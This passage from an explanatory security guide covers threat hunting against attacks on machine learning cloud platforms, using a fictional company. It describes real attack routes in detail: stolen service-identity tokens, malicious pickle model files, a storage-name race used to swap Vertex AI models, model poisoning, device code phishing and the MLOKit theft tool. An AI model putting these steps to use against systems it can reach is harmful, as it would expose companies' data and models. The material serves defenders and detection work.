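- ListNotebookInstances, when he looks for a machine
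- CreateNotebookInstanceLifecycleConfig, when he creates the script
- StopNotebookInstance, when he stops the machine
- UpdateNotebookInstance, when he attaches the script
- StartNotebookInstance, when the machine restarts and runs it

Hawkins's query finds any account that produces all five events from one network address within 24 hours. CloudTrail records administrative actions by default, so Tarnside could run the query without paying for logs of file reads. The query found Hawkins's own attack, but he doesn't report how many harmless matches it would produce. An administrator who adds a package to an existing notebook may well produce the same five.

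Creating a script is probably the rarest of the five, since people list, stop and start notebooks all the time. If Tarnside's data platform group kept its approved scripts in the code repository, an analyst could compare each new script with them and investigate only the unapproved ones. She would need the machine's host logs to find out what an intruder did after the restart.

### Service identities that can do too much

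Programs on a cloud machine usually get a temporary token for the machine's service identity from the metadata service, an internal address reachable from the machine, instead of storing a password. Anyone else who can run code on the machine can usually get the token too, and then do everything the service identity can do. The token request may appear only in the machine's own logs. When an intruder uses the token, the cloud logs record the activity under the service identity, much as they would for an ordinary job.

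An intruder may also try to add his own key to a service identity, so that he can return after the company has reset the passwords he stole. Microsoft (2026) describes how a group it calls Storm-2949 tried this and failed because it lacked the permission. The group went on listing service identities and took over three more user accounts. According to Hive Pro's *Inside Storm-2949’s Cloud Takeover Campaign Targeting Microsoft 365 and Azure*, the group took over accounts by tricking people through the self-service password reset process, and its victims included IT staff and senior leaders. Taking over the extra accounts was lateral movement, and also privilege escalation if any of them had more permissions than the accounts the group already had.

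Few employees try to add a key to an identity they don't manage, so a refused request to do so may give hunters a better lead than thousands of successful reads. A search that covers only successful actions would miss it.

An intruder who steals a service identity's key can do serious damage without escalating privileges if the identity already has powerful permissions, such as the right to delete storage. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes attackers who used compromised Azure service identities to explore a victim's cloud, obtain credentials and delete resources. The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026) reports that the attackers deleted most of the storage accounts they targeted during an 18-hour intrusion.

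### Eighty-six seconds in a serving container

*Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs a much faster attack from Azure Kubernetes Service telemetry. Kubernetes is software that runs containers across a group of machines, called a cluster, and manages them in sets of one or more, called pods. A malicious package arrived in a pod that was serving a model, and credentials left the cluster 86 seconds later. The attacker didn't exploit a catalogued software vulnerability or break out of the container.

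Sharma and Sedai, security researchers at Microsoft, explain why none of the steps stood out. Containers in production machine learning clusters install packages thousands of times a day, and security teams have learned to ignore these installs. The malicious package then requested a token from the metadata service, as legitimate programs in these pods also do, using the same address and request headers. In the telemetry, this looked like a routine call to the cloud platform.

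In the incidents Sharma and Sedai reconstructed, the attacker had compromised an identity used by the automated system that builds and releases software. He changed a model artefact but kept its version label and signed it with a valid credential, so the system released it as usual. Sharma and Sedai also found that almost none of the production pipelines they analysed scanned model files before loading them.

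One such pod can hold credentials for other services in the cluster, credentials for model repositories and build systems, and the service identity's token for the cloud platform. Obtaining them is privilege escalation, because an attacker who could previously only get a package installed can now do far more. Using them to enter the build system would be lateral movement.

Sharma and Sedai say that 51% of the workload identities (Microsoft's term for service identities) observed in production were completely inactive, and they use this as evidence that companies pay little attention to them. The same figure appears in Microsoft's *Understanding the threat landscape for Kubernetes and containerized assets*, where it covers workload identities in general, not just those used for AI. An older Microsoft report gave 40% and defined an inactive identity as one that had not signed in or used a permission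 for at least 90 days.

If about half of Tarnside's service identities are inactive, in line with the 51% figure, the company could remove most of the inactive ones, and a hunter could treat any sudden activity by those that remain as a strong lead. The figure doesn't explain the 86-second theft, because a pod that is serving a model is probably using its service identity.

The timing comes from one reconstruction, and the researchers say most breaches still take hours or days. But no analyst could read an alert, investigate it and respond in 86 seconds, so Tarnside would need an automatic control, such as blocking connections from serving containers to unapproved destinations. Microsoft also recommends rebuilding a container when it needs an update, rather than changing it while it runs. If Tarnside followed this advice, its serving containers would have no reason to install packages, so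 any installation would be worth investigating.

### ModeLeak and later research on Vertex AI

Google's machine learning platform, Vertex AI, runs customers' jobs under service agents, which are service identities that Google manages. A customer keeps its resources, and the settings for who may use them, in a "project". Vertex AI runs much of the work in separate projects that belong to Google.

In November 2024, *ModeLeak*, from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, reported two vulnerabilities in Google's Vertex AI platform. To exploit the first, the researchers needed only permission to create a custom training job. Their job ran under a service agent that could read, write and delete files in all of the project's storage and access every table in its BigQuery database. This privilege escalation was possible because the service agent's permissions were too broad.

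For the second, they altered a model so that it would give them control of the machine that served it, then deployed it in a test project. This gave them a different service identity, which could view resources but failed when they tried to create or delete them. The identity could also reach other clusters, and from there the researchers downloaded every model deployed in the project, along with the adapters of fine-tuned language models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that customises a large model, and Google's console did not let customers export these fine-tuned models. Moving between clusters was lateral movement. The attack as a whole was privilege escalation, because permission to deploy one model let the researchers copy every model in the project.

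A customer might have had trouble detecting the second theft. The researchers copied the models from storage in one of Google's own projects, so the customer's artefact store log would probably not have recorded those reads. The deployment of the altered model was the more promising lead.

Google fixed both issues, but Unit 42 doesn't describe the fixes. More recent work found other ways to reach the same service agents. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) examined Ray on Vertex AI, which spreads machine learning work across many machines. It found that a user with the read-only "Viewer" role could click a link in Google's console and get root access to the cluster's main machine. From there, the user could take the token of the Custom Code Service Agent, the same kind of agent Unit 42 used in its first attack. With the token, the user could not take over other accounts but could read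 and write the project's storage and BigQuery data.

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the service was "working as intended", but passed their report to its product team. A vendor may intend a service agent to have these permissions but not intend every viewer to be able to use them. This is escalation by the before-and-after test, because an account that could only view settings could now change data. A company that can't wait for a fix can remove the relevant permissions from viewers who don't need computing access.

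Shparaga and Hasson found a similar problem in Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs customers' AI agents. Someone allowed to update an agent could add code to it and take the token of its service agent, which could read stored files and the agent's conversations and memories. Unit 42's *Double Agents* also showed that this service agent could, by default, read all the files stored in the customer's project. Google responded by documenting the permissions more clearly and recommending that customers replace the default identity with their own, with only the permissions the agent needs. Customers who keep the default identity remain exposed.

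Unit 42 also found that the tokens' scopes, which limit the services a token can be used for, included Gmail and Google Drive. The default permissions did not allow access to either, so the broad scopes weakened one layer of protection but did not by themselves expose company email.

### Code that runs when a model loads

Python programs often save models as pickle files. These files can contain instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries them out as it loads the file, before the program can check what it has received. Whoever writes the file can therefore run code on the machine that loads it. Some newer formats, such as SafeTensors, store the weights without allowing such code.

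To use this route, an attacker must place a file where someone will load it. He might publish it on a site for sharing models or, if he has write permission, replace a file in the artefact store, as Hawkins did when he poisoned a model. The code in the file runs with the permissions of the program that loads it. If a Tarnside data scientist loads the file in her notebook, an outside attacker gains her permissions. If she planted the file herself, she would gain further permissions only when a program with more permissions than hers, such as the serving endpoint, loaded it.

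In *Pickle in the Middle*, Hadad (2026) showed that an attacker could replace a Vertex AI model without any access to the victim's project. Google's software for uploading models used a predictable name for its default storage area. Before uploading, it checked whether an area with that name existed but not who owned it. An attacker who created the area first would receive the victim's model and could swap the file before Google's service read it. In Hadad's test, the swap took about 1.4 seconds, and Google's service read the file about a second later.

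When the victim deployed the model, the hidden code sent the attacker a token for the deployment's service identity. With this token, Hadad could list the names of the victim's BigQuery tables and read models from other deployments, including a complete one with its weights. The identity had the same name, custom-online-prediction, as the one in the second ModeLeak attack, and it could still read other deployments' models more than a year after Unit 42 published that research.

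Google fixed the upload problem by adding a random part to the storage name on 31 March 2026 and a check on who owned the storage on 15 April. These changes stop the swap but don't reduce what the service identity can read, so an attacker who got code into a deployed model some other way might still be able to use that identity.

The victim's storage logs would probably not have shown the swap, because the upload went to storage in someone else's project. To help detect such a swap, Tarnside could compute a model's hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, before uploading the model, then check that the file in the registry has the same hash. In Hadad's test, the file had also grown from 601 to 2,945 bytes.

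### Testing models by running them

A company can scan a model file without loading it, usually by looking for functions that attackers use. Many harmless models use some of the same functions, and attackers can often choose others. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs the model in a separate process and records what the model does.

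ModelShield records system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network. Loading one model can cause thousands of these calls, most of them from the machine learning library. ModelShield therefore labels each call with the loading or running step that caused it, and keeps the label when the work passes to another process. It then compares the sequence of calls with 195 attack patterns. Reading a sensitive file matches a theft pattern only if the process also does something harmful with the data, such as sending a similar number of bytes to an outside address.

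Ali and Case compared ModelShield with other tools on three sets of models. The first was an existing collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. The second covered 29 published ways of hiding an attack from scanners. The third was the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found among 145,000 on public sites.

| Tool | Malicious models found, of 84 | Harmless models flagged, of 252 | Disguised attacks found, of 29 | Public malicious models found, of 41 |
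|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 29 | 41 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 19 | 38 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 14 | 23 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 9 | 12 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 18 | 33 |

In the first test, ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84 malicious models. Ali and Case say that none of these was a classification error, because ModelShield flagged every harmful pattern it observed. Of the 37, 23 ran but did nothing harmful (most only printed text), four failed to run properly, and one had been wrongly labelled as malicious. The other nine needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. Without the first 28, ModelShield found 47 of 56 models, or 84%. It found five more after the researchers installed the missing software, raising the share to 93%.

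The right figure to use depends on what a company wants to know. A hidden instruction that only prints a greeting does no damage, but Tarnside might still want to reject any model that contains one. ModelAudit, PickleScan and ModelScan, which don't run the model, did better for that purpose, but they also raised more false alarms. Ali and Case recommend using both tools that run the model and tools that don't.

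ModelShield's perfect score on the second set shows that disguising the code doesn't change what it does when it runs. But 25 of the 29 attacks were attempts to read a private login key, so the test is weaker evidence of how the tool would handle other kinds of attack.

The last column is biased in ModelShield's favour, because Ali and Case built that set from its own findings. To address this, they ran the other scanners on 10,000 of the models. The scanners flagged 565, and eight of those were malicious. ModelShield had found five of the eight, which suggests that it misses a fair number of real cases, although the sample is small. The base-rate problem also appears again here, since analysts spending ten minutes on each of the 565 models would need about 94 hours to find the eight.

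All 41 malicious models were on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, where the researchers scanned 105,000 uploads from March to May 2026. About one upload in 2,600 was malicious. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so some of the others may have been experiments or demonstrations. One of the two gave its author remote control of any machine that loaded it. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and the site's scanners had not flagged it. Its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes, so even a check on file size would have raised suspicion. The other model collected system details and environment variables, which often hold credentials, and sent both to outside addresses. By 19 August the researchers had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones.

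ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 2.3 for ModelScan and less than a tenth of a second for PickleScan. The delay would hardly matter to Tarnside, which might download a few dozen models a week. More seriously, ModelShield can miss code that acts only under conditions that don't arise during the test. Checking a model at download also can't catch a file that someone replaces later, as in Hadad's attack, so Tarnside would need to compare hashes again at deployment.

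### Signals and their innocent explanations

A hunter can search for several signs of these routes, but each sign also has an ordinary cause, so she needs to know how to tell an attack from normal activity.

| Signal | What an intruder may be doing | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service identity acts from a new network address | Using a stolen key or token | The company has moved a job to another cloud region | Who owns the address, and whether anyone planned the move |
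| An identity becomes active after 90 days or more | Using a forgotten account | A yearly audit or a rarely used training job | The scheduler's records |
| An account tests its permissions and then reads stored secrets | Finding out what a stolen identity can open | A new deployment program checks its access and fetches its own passwords | Whether the secrets belong to that program |
| A worker process, which trains or serves models in the background, starts a shell (a program for running typed commands) | Running code hidden in a model or package | A library compiles code or looks for graphics processors | The commands, the model it had just loaded and any new outside connection |
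| Someone attaches a new start-up script to a notebook | Taking over the machine | An administrator installs a package | Whether the script matches an approved one |
| Someone adds a key to a service identity | Preparing to return later | An administrator replaces an expiring key | Whether the identity's owner asked for it, and whether the old key disappears |

An unfamiliar IP address is a stronger signal for service identities than for people, because data scientists travel and work from home, whereas a training job normally runs on the company's own cloud machines. But some cloud services give a job a new address every time it runs. In those cases the hunter should compare the networks that own the addresses, or nearly every job will look new.

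Permission checks are most informative when many of them fail. In the second ModeLeak attack, the researchers couldn't list their permissions, so they tested them, and the platform then refused their attempts to create and delete things. A faulty deployment program can produce a similar burst of refusals, but it usually repeats the same few requests. An intruder who doesn't know his permissions is likely to try many different requests. An innocent explanation would be much less likely if secrets belonging to several unrelated applications were read soon afterwards.

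Hunters should pay more attention to a shell on a serving machine than to one on a training machine. Data scientists routinely start shells from notebooks, and training code often uses them to prepare files. A serving machine that only scores purchases for fraud should rarely need a shell after startup. If one appears just after the machine loads a new model, the hunter should keep a copy of the model file and find out who wrote it to the artefact store.

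Serving containers install a package and then request a token too often for that sequence to be worth an alert. As with large reads of data, a hunter can narrow the search by also requiring a connection to a destination that the container has never contacted. Most of the remaining matches would probably come from a library that had changed its download server. For the rest, the hunter would check whether anyone had used the container's token from outside Tarnside's network.

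## Theft of training and business data

The intruder who started with a marketing analyst's password and found the training jobs' key can now read every purchase on record. He could next commit any of four kinds of data theft, and Tarnside's logs would record some much better than others.

### Four kinds of data theft

He might copy a training set, such as the cleaned table of purchases used to build the fraud model. If Tarnside has turned on the data lake's data-plane log, a hunter can see every file he read.

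He might instead copy the documents that a model retrieves. Suppose Tarnside has built its complaints assistant, which looks up relevant letters and passes them to a language model before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The letters sit in a document store, and the search index often holds a second copy of their text. If the intruder copies the letters directly from either place, the reads appear in that system's log. If he asks the assistant for one letter after another, the storage log shows only the assistant's service identity making its usual reads. To find him, a hunter needs the application's log of who asked and which letters the assistant fetched.

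An intruder can also read records without downloading them. Finding out where one politician shops takes only a few rows on a screen. A query log may record the account used, the query and the number of rows returned, but not whether the intruder photographed the screen, so Tarnside would have to treat those rows as stolen. Public notices often leave the same uncertainty. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), for example, reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets.

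Finally, he might recover training data from a model's behaviour without opening the data itself. The serving endpoint's log might show many requests, but the data lake's log would have no trace of the theft. If he has already copied the model, he can query it on his own machine, and Tarnside will have a record only of the copying.

### From the first listing to the transfer

A thief who is new to a company usually has to find out what data it has. He lists the datasets, opens a few to see what they contain, reads all of each one he wants, and copies them out of the company's systems.

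| Step | Record it leaves | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Listing datasets | Usually a control-plane log entry, though Google Cloud counts it as data access | A data scientist browses the catalogue |
| Sampling | Small reads of many datasets in the data-plane log, or short queries in a database's query log | A new employee learns her way around |
| Bulk read | Thousands of reads in the data-plane log | A training job |
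| Transfer | A network log entry with the outside address and the amount of data | A backup, or a delivery to a supplier |

Sampling may be the best stage to hunt for, because the thief hasn't yet taken much. Established data scientists mostly know which tables they need, so an account that opens the first rows of thirty unrelated tables in an afternoon is unusual unless its owner has just joined.

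The bulk read and the transfer are often the same event. If the thief reads the data lake from his own computer, the data goes straight from the cloud provider to him and never crosses Tarnside's office network. The address in the storage log is then the only record of where the data went. If he first gathers the files on a Tarnside machine, the defenders have some time to stop him before he transfers them out.

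*Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, a January 2025 study by Hawkins and his colleague Chris Thompson for X-Force Red, describes an attack on a customer of BigML, a hosted machine learning service. The attacker finds an API key, which is a password for programs, in one of the customer's public code repositories, then checks that the key works, lists the private datasets with their ID numbers, and downloads one.

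An attacker who finds a customer's BigML key doesn't need to escalate privileges or take over anyone's computer. Everything he does after finding the key happens on BigML's servers, so the customer's host and network logs would probably contain no trace of it. A threat hunter depends on BigML's record of the requests. The key may be old, because BigML's keys never expire. Hawkins and Thompson recommend replacing keys often and using BigML's alternative keys, which customers can limit to particular resources.

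Hawkins and Thompson also found a lack of public detection rules for misuse of these platforms, and they explain how to detect when someone lists or downloads datasets. A rule for listing alone would match everyone who opens the catalogue. If Tarnside used BigML, it could look for a key used to list the datasets and then download one from an address new to that key. Hawkins and Thompson released a tool that performs these steps, so a blue team can see what records those steps leave before an attack.

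### Two readers of the same 2 terabytes

Suppose Tarnside's purchase history fills 8,000 files of 250 megabytes each, or 2 terabytes. A training job reads all of them on Tuesday night, and a thief does the same on Thursday night with a stolen key for the same service identity. A rule based on volume can't distinguish the two nights because the number of files and the amount of data are the same.

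The table also includes a thief who has taken over a data scientist's account and submits a training job of his own.

| | Ordinary training job | Thief with the stolen key | Thief who submits a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity in the storage log | Training jobs' service identity | The same | The same, though the scheduler names the data scientist |
| Destination | A Tarnside machine, which sends a 40-megabyte model to the artefact store | An outside address | A Tarnside machine, then an outside address |
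| Timing | 27 minutes at night | About 22 hours, starting at night | 27 minutes at night, then the transfer |
| Code that made the request | The team's training program | A general download program | A script that isn't in the code repository |
| Job record | Yes | None | Yes |

The times are based on assumed speeds of 10 gigabits per second for reads by Tarnside's machines and 200 megabits per second for the thief's home connection. Two terabytes is 16 million megabits, which takes 1,600 seconds at the higher speed and 80,000 seconds at the lower. Because speed depends on the connection, a fast read doesn't rule out theft.

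The best test for a stolen key is to check each bulk read against the job record. The hunter looks for a job that was running at the time on the machine that made the read. If there isn't one, the key may have been stolen. But a data scientist who reads all the historical data from her notebook won't have a job record either, so the hunter has to check the address the read came from and perhaps ask her.

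This test fails against a thief who submits a job, because the scheduler has a proper record of it. The destination of the job's output is more useful. An ordinary job reads 2 terabytes and produces a 40-megabyte model. The thief's job has to send out the whole dataset, which would be 200 gigabytes even if he compressed it to a tenth of its size, or 5,000 times the size of the model. A job that cleans data also writes nearly as much as it reads, but it should write to Tarnside's own storage.

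Identifying the code that made the request can support either test. Storage logs often include the name of the requesting program, but the program supplies that name itself, so a familiar name is weak evidence that the request was legitimate. An unfamiliar name is still worth checking. For the submitted job, the hunter can compare the script with the versions in the code repository. Data scientists often run scripts they haven't saved there, so a missing version matters mainly when the machine has also sent a lot of data outside the organization.

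### Decoy records and credentials

A decoy is something Tarnside plants where an intruder might find it but nobody has a reason to use it. A decoy table could have a name that suggests full card numbers but contain only invented customers, and any read of it raises an alert. A decoy credential is a realistic-looking key that grants no access, left in a notebook or settings file. Any attempt to use it raises an alert.

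Legitimate work rarely touches a decoy, so there are few false alarms and the base-rate problem mostly disappears. The exceptions are programs that open everything, such as backups, catalogue builders and scanners that test any key they find. Tarnside can identify and exempt most of these in the first week, but it would then miss a thief who had stolen an exempt program's identity.

A decoy can also miss a thief who never touches it. Suppose the lake has 200 tables, four of them decoys, and an intruder samples 20 at random. The chance that he opens at least one decoy is

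1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197) ≈ 35%.

A tempting name should make a thief more likely to open a decoy table. But a data scientist leaving for a competitor already knows which table she wants, so she would probably never open the decoy.

Tarnside can't raise an alert whenever someone reads the decoy records inside a real table, because every training job reads the whole table. Instead, it gives an invented customer an email address that it monitors and uses nowhere else. If a message arrives there, or the customer appears in a sample that criminals offer for sale, somebody has probably taken the table. Using different invented customers in each copy of the table would help Tarnside identify which copy leaked. The warning comes only after the theft, perhaps months later.

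Decoys fail when people mix them into real training data by mistake. If a data scientist adds the folder containing the decoy table to a nightly job's inputs, the job raises an alert every night until an analyst turns the rule off. If she copies the folder elsewhere, the copying raises one alert, but no rule covers the new copy.

The invented records also affect the model. If the decoy table contains 2,000 disputed purchases and the real data contains 50,000, nearly 4% of the fraud examples used in training are invented. A language model trained on a decoy credential might repeat it to an employee, who could set off an alert by trying it. Tarnside should keep a list of its decoys outside the data lake and have the import job remove them before training. Someone in the data platform group has to know about the decoys, even if most of the data scientists don't.

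### The 2024 thefts from Snowflake customers

In 2024 criminals stole data from many customers of Snowflake, a cloud service where companies store and analyse large datasets. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted*, 165 organisations received warnings that they might have been exposed. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* names Santander and Ticketmaster among the victims. The thieves advertised the data on criminal forums and demanded money from its owners. Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach* puts their gains at more than $2 million.

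The security firm Mandiant (2024) traced every case it handled to compromised customer credentials and found no evidence that a breach of Snowflake's own systems was the cause. The thieves got the credentials from infostealers, malicious programs that collect saved passwords from infected computers. CyberMaterial's *UNC5537 Attacks Snowflake Customers* (2024) reports that one infection dated from November 2020, so at least one password had probably gone unchanged for more than three years. The affected accounts also lacked a second login check and limits on where people could sign in from.

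The thefts followed much the same order as the BigML scenario, with an extra step to prepare the files. Mandiant saw the thieves check whether an account could open a table before they chose it. According to CyberMaterial's *UNC5537 Threat Actor*, they then listed the existing storage areas, created a temporary one, copied the data into it in compressed form and downloaded the result. Snowflake deletes a temporary area when its creator's session ends, but Snowflake's query history keeps the commands for 365 days by default, so customers had evidence of the thefts without having to turn anything on.

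Mandiant published a hunting guide based on these investigations. The clearest sign in the guide is a sharp rise in the number of different tables that a compromised account opens. Mandiant recommends comparing each account with its own average, because a busy service identity's high counts can hide unusual activity by other accounts. At Tarnside, a reporting program might open 400 tables a day and a marketing analyst five. If a thief used the analyst's account to open 60 tables in a day, that would be far fewer than the program's 400 but twelve times the analyst's average.

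Another lead was a large number of permission checks naming individual users, which came before the theft in several cases. The thieves also ran several thousand identical queries on three separate days. Mandiant's search for such repeats starts from network addresses already known to be hostile, so it helps measure a known intrusion rather than discover a new one.

One of the guide's filters would be risky in a machine learning environment. When Mandiant searched for unusually long queries, it cut the results from 60,000 to around 500 by excluding the two noisiest program names. One was a connector for Python, the language most data scientists use. At Tarnside, this filter would remove a lot of legitimate activity from the results, but also any theft carried out from a notebook.

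A program's name is more useful when combined with other evidence. Datadog Security Labs notes that DBeaver, a free database tool, has legitimate uses, but treats it as a strong sign of compromise when it appears with a particular version of Windows Server. The security company Mitiga (2024) recommends looking for users who open a data resource for the first time. That search would find a thief who used the analyst's account to open the customer table, but not one who copied only the tables she reads every day.

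### Training data stolen through a supplier in 2026

In October 2026 attackers broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for other businesses. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two breaches, one that Fireworks discovered on 6 October and another on 24 October through a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reports that the attackers reached parts of some customers' datasets and unfinished model weights. The attackers mainly resold stolen access to language models, so they may not have been after the datasets.

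One customer was Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. It had given Fireworks a key to a read-only storage area containing records of its coding agent at work. Most of the records were from 2025, and Cursor had permission to use them for training. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says an attacker obtained the key after Fireworks exposed it, and copied data from the storage area.

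A few of the records contained users' credentials that Cursor hadn't removed. Hawkins and Thompson had warned that training data for coding assistants might contain credentials. Starting with these credentials, the attacker got into some of the online tools Cursor's staff used, and through them reached archived source code and customer support messages. On 29 October he used another stolen credential to put malicious copies of Claude Code, a popular extension, in the store where Cursor's users get add-ons. The copies were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one.

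Cursor says its monitoring identified the unauthorised activity but does not say which step triggered the alert. An alert on the first bulk read might have prevented everything that followed, but one on the later logins would have come after the data had gone. Cursor has since limited where its suppliers' credentials work, when possible, so that a stolen key is useless elsewhere. It has also expanded its scanning for credentials in internal data. A decoy credential among the records might have given an earlier warning, although Cursor would have had to remove it before using them for training.

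According to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, an attacker used a supplier's valid credentials on 7 October to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for that supplier. Uber's alerts did not go off, and it learned of the theft two days later, when the supplier told it. *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People* (Arghire, 2026) puts the number of people affected at 150,000. David says that Uber, Cursor and Notion all trace their incidents to Fireworks, but that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind all three.

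Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had trouble working out what the thieves had taken. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that the thieves had reached a small set of data. Notion investigated and found only synthetic test data, according to its *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). It disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted all its data at Fireworks on 4 November. Two days later, Fireworks warned that the thieves might have reached customer data. When Fireworks confirmed the final dataset on 8 November, Notion discovered that it contained customers' conversations with its AI assistant.

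Deleting the data limited what another intruder could steal, but Notion then had to rely on Fireworks for a copy of the affected dataset. A customer in that position should cut off access immediately, then save the access logs and a protected copy of the data before deleting anything.

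## Theft of model files

The key that the intruder found in a shared notebook belongs to the training jobs and opens both the data lake and the artefact store, so he can also steal the fraud model by copying its files.

A thief may need more than the weights to run a stolen model. Suppose Tarnside's fraud model takes in 300 numbers for each purchase, such as the hours since the customer last used the card. The thief also needs the code that calculates those numbers and puts them in the right order. A language model needs its configuration and its tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments that the model processes. Teams usually store all of this together so that a colleague can reload the model later, so a thief who can copy the weights can usually copy the rest too.

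Read access is enough to steal a model because a computer has to copy a file before it can use it. Tarnside can't let an account load the model without also letting it keep a copy. Encryption in the artefact store usually doesn't prevent this, since the storage service decrypts files for every account allowed to read them. Tarnside could encrypt its released models with a separate key that fewer accounts can use, but the deployment program and the serving endpoint would still need that key. Because the original file stays in place, the theft doesn't cause any job failures that would prompt someone to investigate.

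### Models copied with stolen credentials

IBM's X-Force Red published two studies of these thefts in 2025. In January, Hawkins and Thompson covered Azure ML (Microsoft's machine learning platform), Vertex AI and BigML, where they copied a dataset. Later that year, Hawkins copied models from SageMaker and MLflow. Both studies start with an intruder who already has a working credential.

| Platform | Stolen credential | Where the intruder got it | Logs that would record the copying |
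|---|---|---|---|
| Azure ML | A data scientist's access token | A phishing message | Azure ML's model log and the storage read log, both off by default |
| Vertex AI | A machine learning engineer's access token | The engineer's workstation | Data Access logs, off by default |
| SageMaker | Amazon keys with read-only permissions | A public code repository | CloudTrail, with file reads off by default |
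| MLflow | A user name and password | Plain text in a notebook | The MLflow server's access log, if the company keeps one |

In the Azure ML case, the intruder used device code phishing. Microsoft lets people sign in on a device without a keyboard by typing a short code into a web page on another device. The intruder starts such a sign-in and persuades the data scientist to enter the code. She enters it on Microsoft's real page and passes any second login check herself, but the access token goes to him. He can then use the token to list the workspaces she belongs to and the models in each one, and download the models. The odd sign-in is probably the best early lead, because everything after it looks like her own work.

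The Vertex AI case takes longer. An employee runs a malicious program, and the intruder gains higher permissions in Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on many company networks. The intruder uses them to reach the engineer's workstation, where Google's command-line program has stored access tokens. The model may not yet be available as a file, so the intruder has Vertex AI export it to a storage area the engineer can open, then downloads it. The export creates a second copy of the model, so a hunter can look for exported models that nobody remembers requesting, even if Tarnside never turned on read logging.

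In Hawkins's SageMaker case, the read-only keys included SageMaker permissions, which let the intruder list the models and locate their files, and permissions for S3, Amazon's object storage, which let him copy the files. If a company removes only the SageMaker permissions, an intruder who knows or can guess where the files are can still copy them. Amazon's ready-made S3 policy covers every storage area in the account, so replacing it with a policy for named areas would reduce the number of storage areas one leaked key can open.

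The intruder needed no cloud key to steal the model files from MLflow. They signed in with the password from the notebook, listed the registered models and requested their files from the server. As with the complaints assistant, the storage log records only the server's service identity when MLflow fetches a file for a user.

An intruder can also reach the model files without starting with a credential for the machine learning platform. In another of Hawkins's scenarios, the intruder finds a token for the company's code repository on a shared drive and uses it to change a project file. Automation fetches the new version and runs it on a SageMaker instance, which gives the intruder control of that machine and access to any credentials in its environment variables. The repository records the change under the token owner's name. Tarnside could require a second person to approve changes before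 the automation runs them. An analyst who finds an unexpected connection from a training machine should check what code changed just before it.

Poisoning can lead to more theft. Hawkins notes that once a poisoned model runs an intruder's code on the serving endpoint, the intruder could copy the deployed model or intercept its inputs and outputs.

These studies show what an intruder can do with a stolen credential, but they don't measure how often defenders notice or estimate how easily an intruder obtains the credential. Hawkins doesn't report how many clients his team tested or how many of them raised an alarm.

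### The MLOKit test tool

MLOKit, the tool that Hawkins and Thompson released, can copy models as well as datasets once a tester gives it a working credential. It sends the platform ordinary requests rather than exploiting a software flaw, so no vendor update will stop it.

Hawkins dates the first version of MLOKit to January 2025, when it covered the three platforms in the first study. Version 1.1, in June, brought the total to five platforms and nine modules, including poisoning and notebook attacks such as the start-up script takeover. According to *MLOKit*, which Hawkins published under the handle h4wkst3r, version 1.2 also works with Palantir's AI platform, where it can copy datasets but not models.

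Tarnside's red team could use the tool to copy a worthless model that the data scientists had registered for the purpose. If the SIEM has no record of the download, the company has found a logging gap without risking a real model. If the SIEM has the record but raised no alert, the detection rule needs improvement. Detecting the copy once would be little evidence that the company could detect an intruder who used another program or worked more slowly.

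### The SageMaker query, condition by condition

Hawkins published a query for finding SageMaker model theft in CloudTrail. It returns any identity that produces four kinds of event from one network address within 24 hours.

| Event | What happened | Log | Who causes it innocently |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListModels | Someone asked for a list of models | Control-plane, on by default | A data scientist browsing, or an inventory program |
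| DescribeModel | Someone asked for one model's details, including where its file is | Control-plane, on by default | A deployment program, or an engineer checking which version is live |
| GetObject | Someone read a stored file | Data-plane, off by default | Almost every job and notebook |
| GetBucketVersioning | Someone asked whether a storage area keeps old versions of its files | Control-plane, on by default | A backup program, or an administrator reviewing settings |

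An attacker unfamiliar with the environment uses the list and describe requests to find the file he wants, then GetObject to steal it. The request about old versions is harder to explain, because downloading a file doesn't require it. MLOKit's documentation shows that the tool checks whether it can reach a storage area before replacing a model there, and a similar check may produce this event. If so, this condition partly identifies the tool rather than the theft, and a hunter should also run the query without it.

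The limits on identity and address tie the four events to one user. Without them, the query would match every day, because different people at Tarnside routinely list models and read files. The 24-hour limit works only if the intruder looks and copies within a day, which seems likely when a program does both.

Without GetObject records, the query returns nothing even during a theft. Before relying on the query, a hunter should open a test file in the artefact store and check that her own read appears.

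She also needs searchable logs. AWS offers SQL queries, the kind used here, in CloudTrail Lake. AWS delivers one copy of administrative events to a customer's storage for free, but the customer pays for the storage. A log set up for a single region contains only that region's events, so if Tarnside trains models in Ireland, keeps their files in Frankfurt and logs only Ireland, the listing would appear but the download wouldn't. AWS recommends logging all regions.

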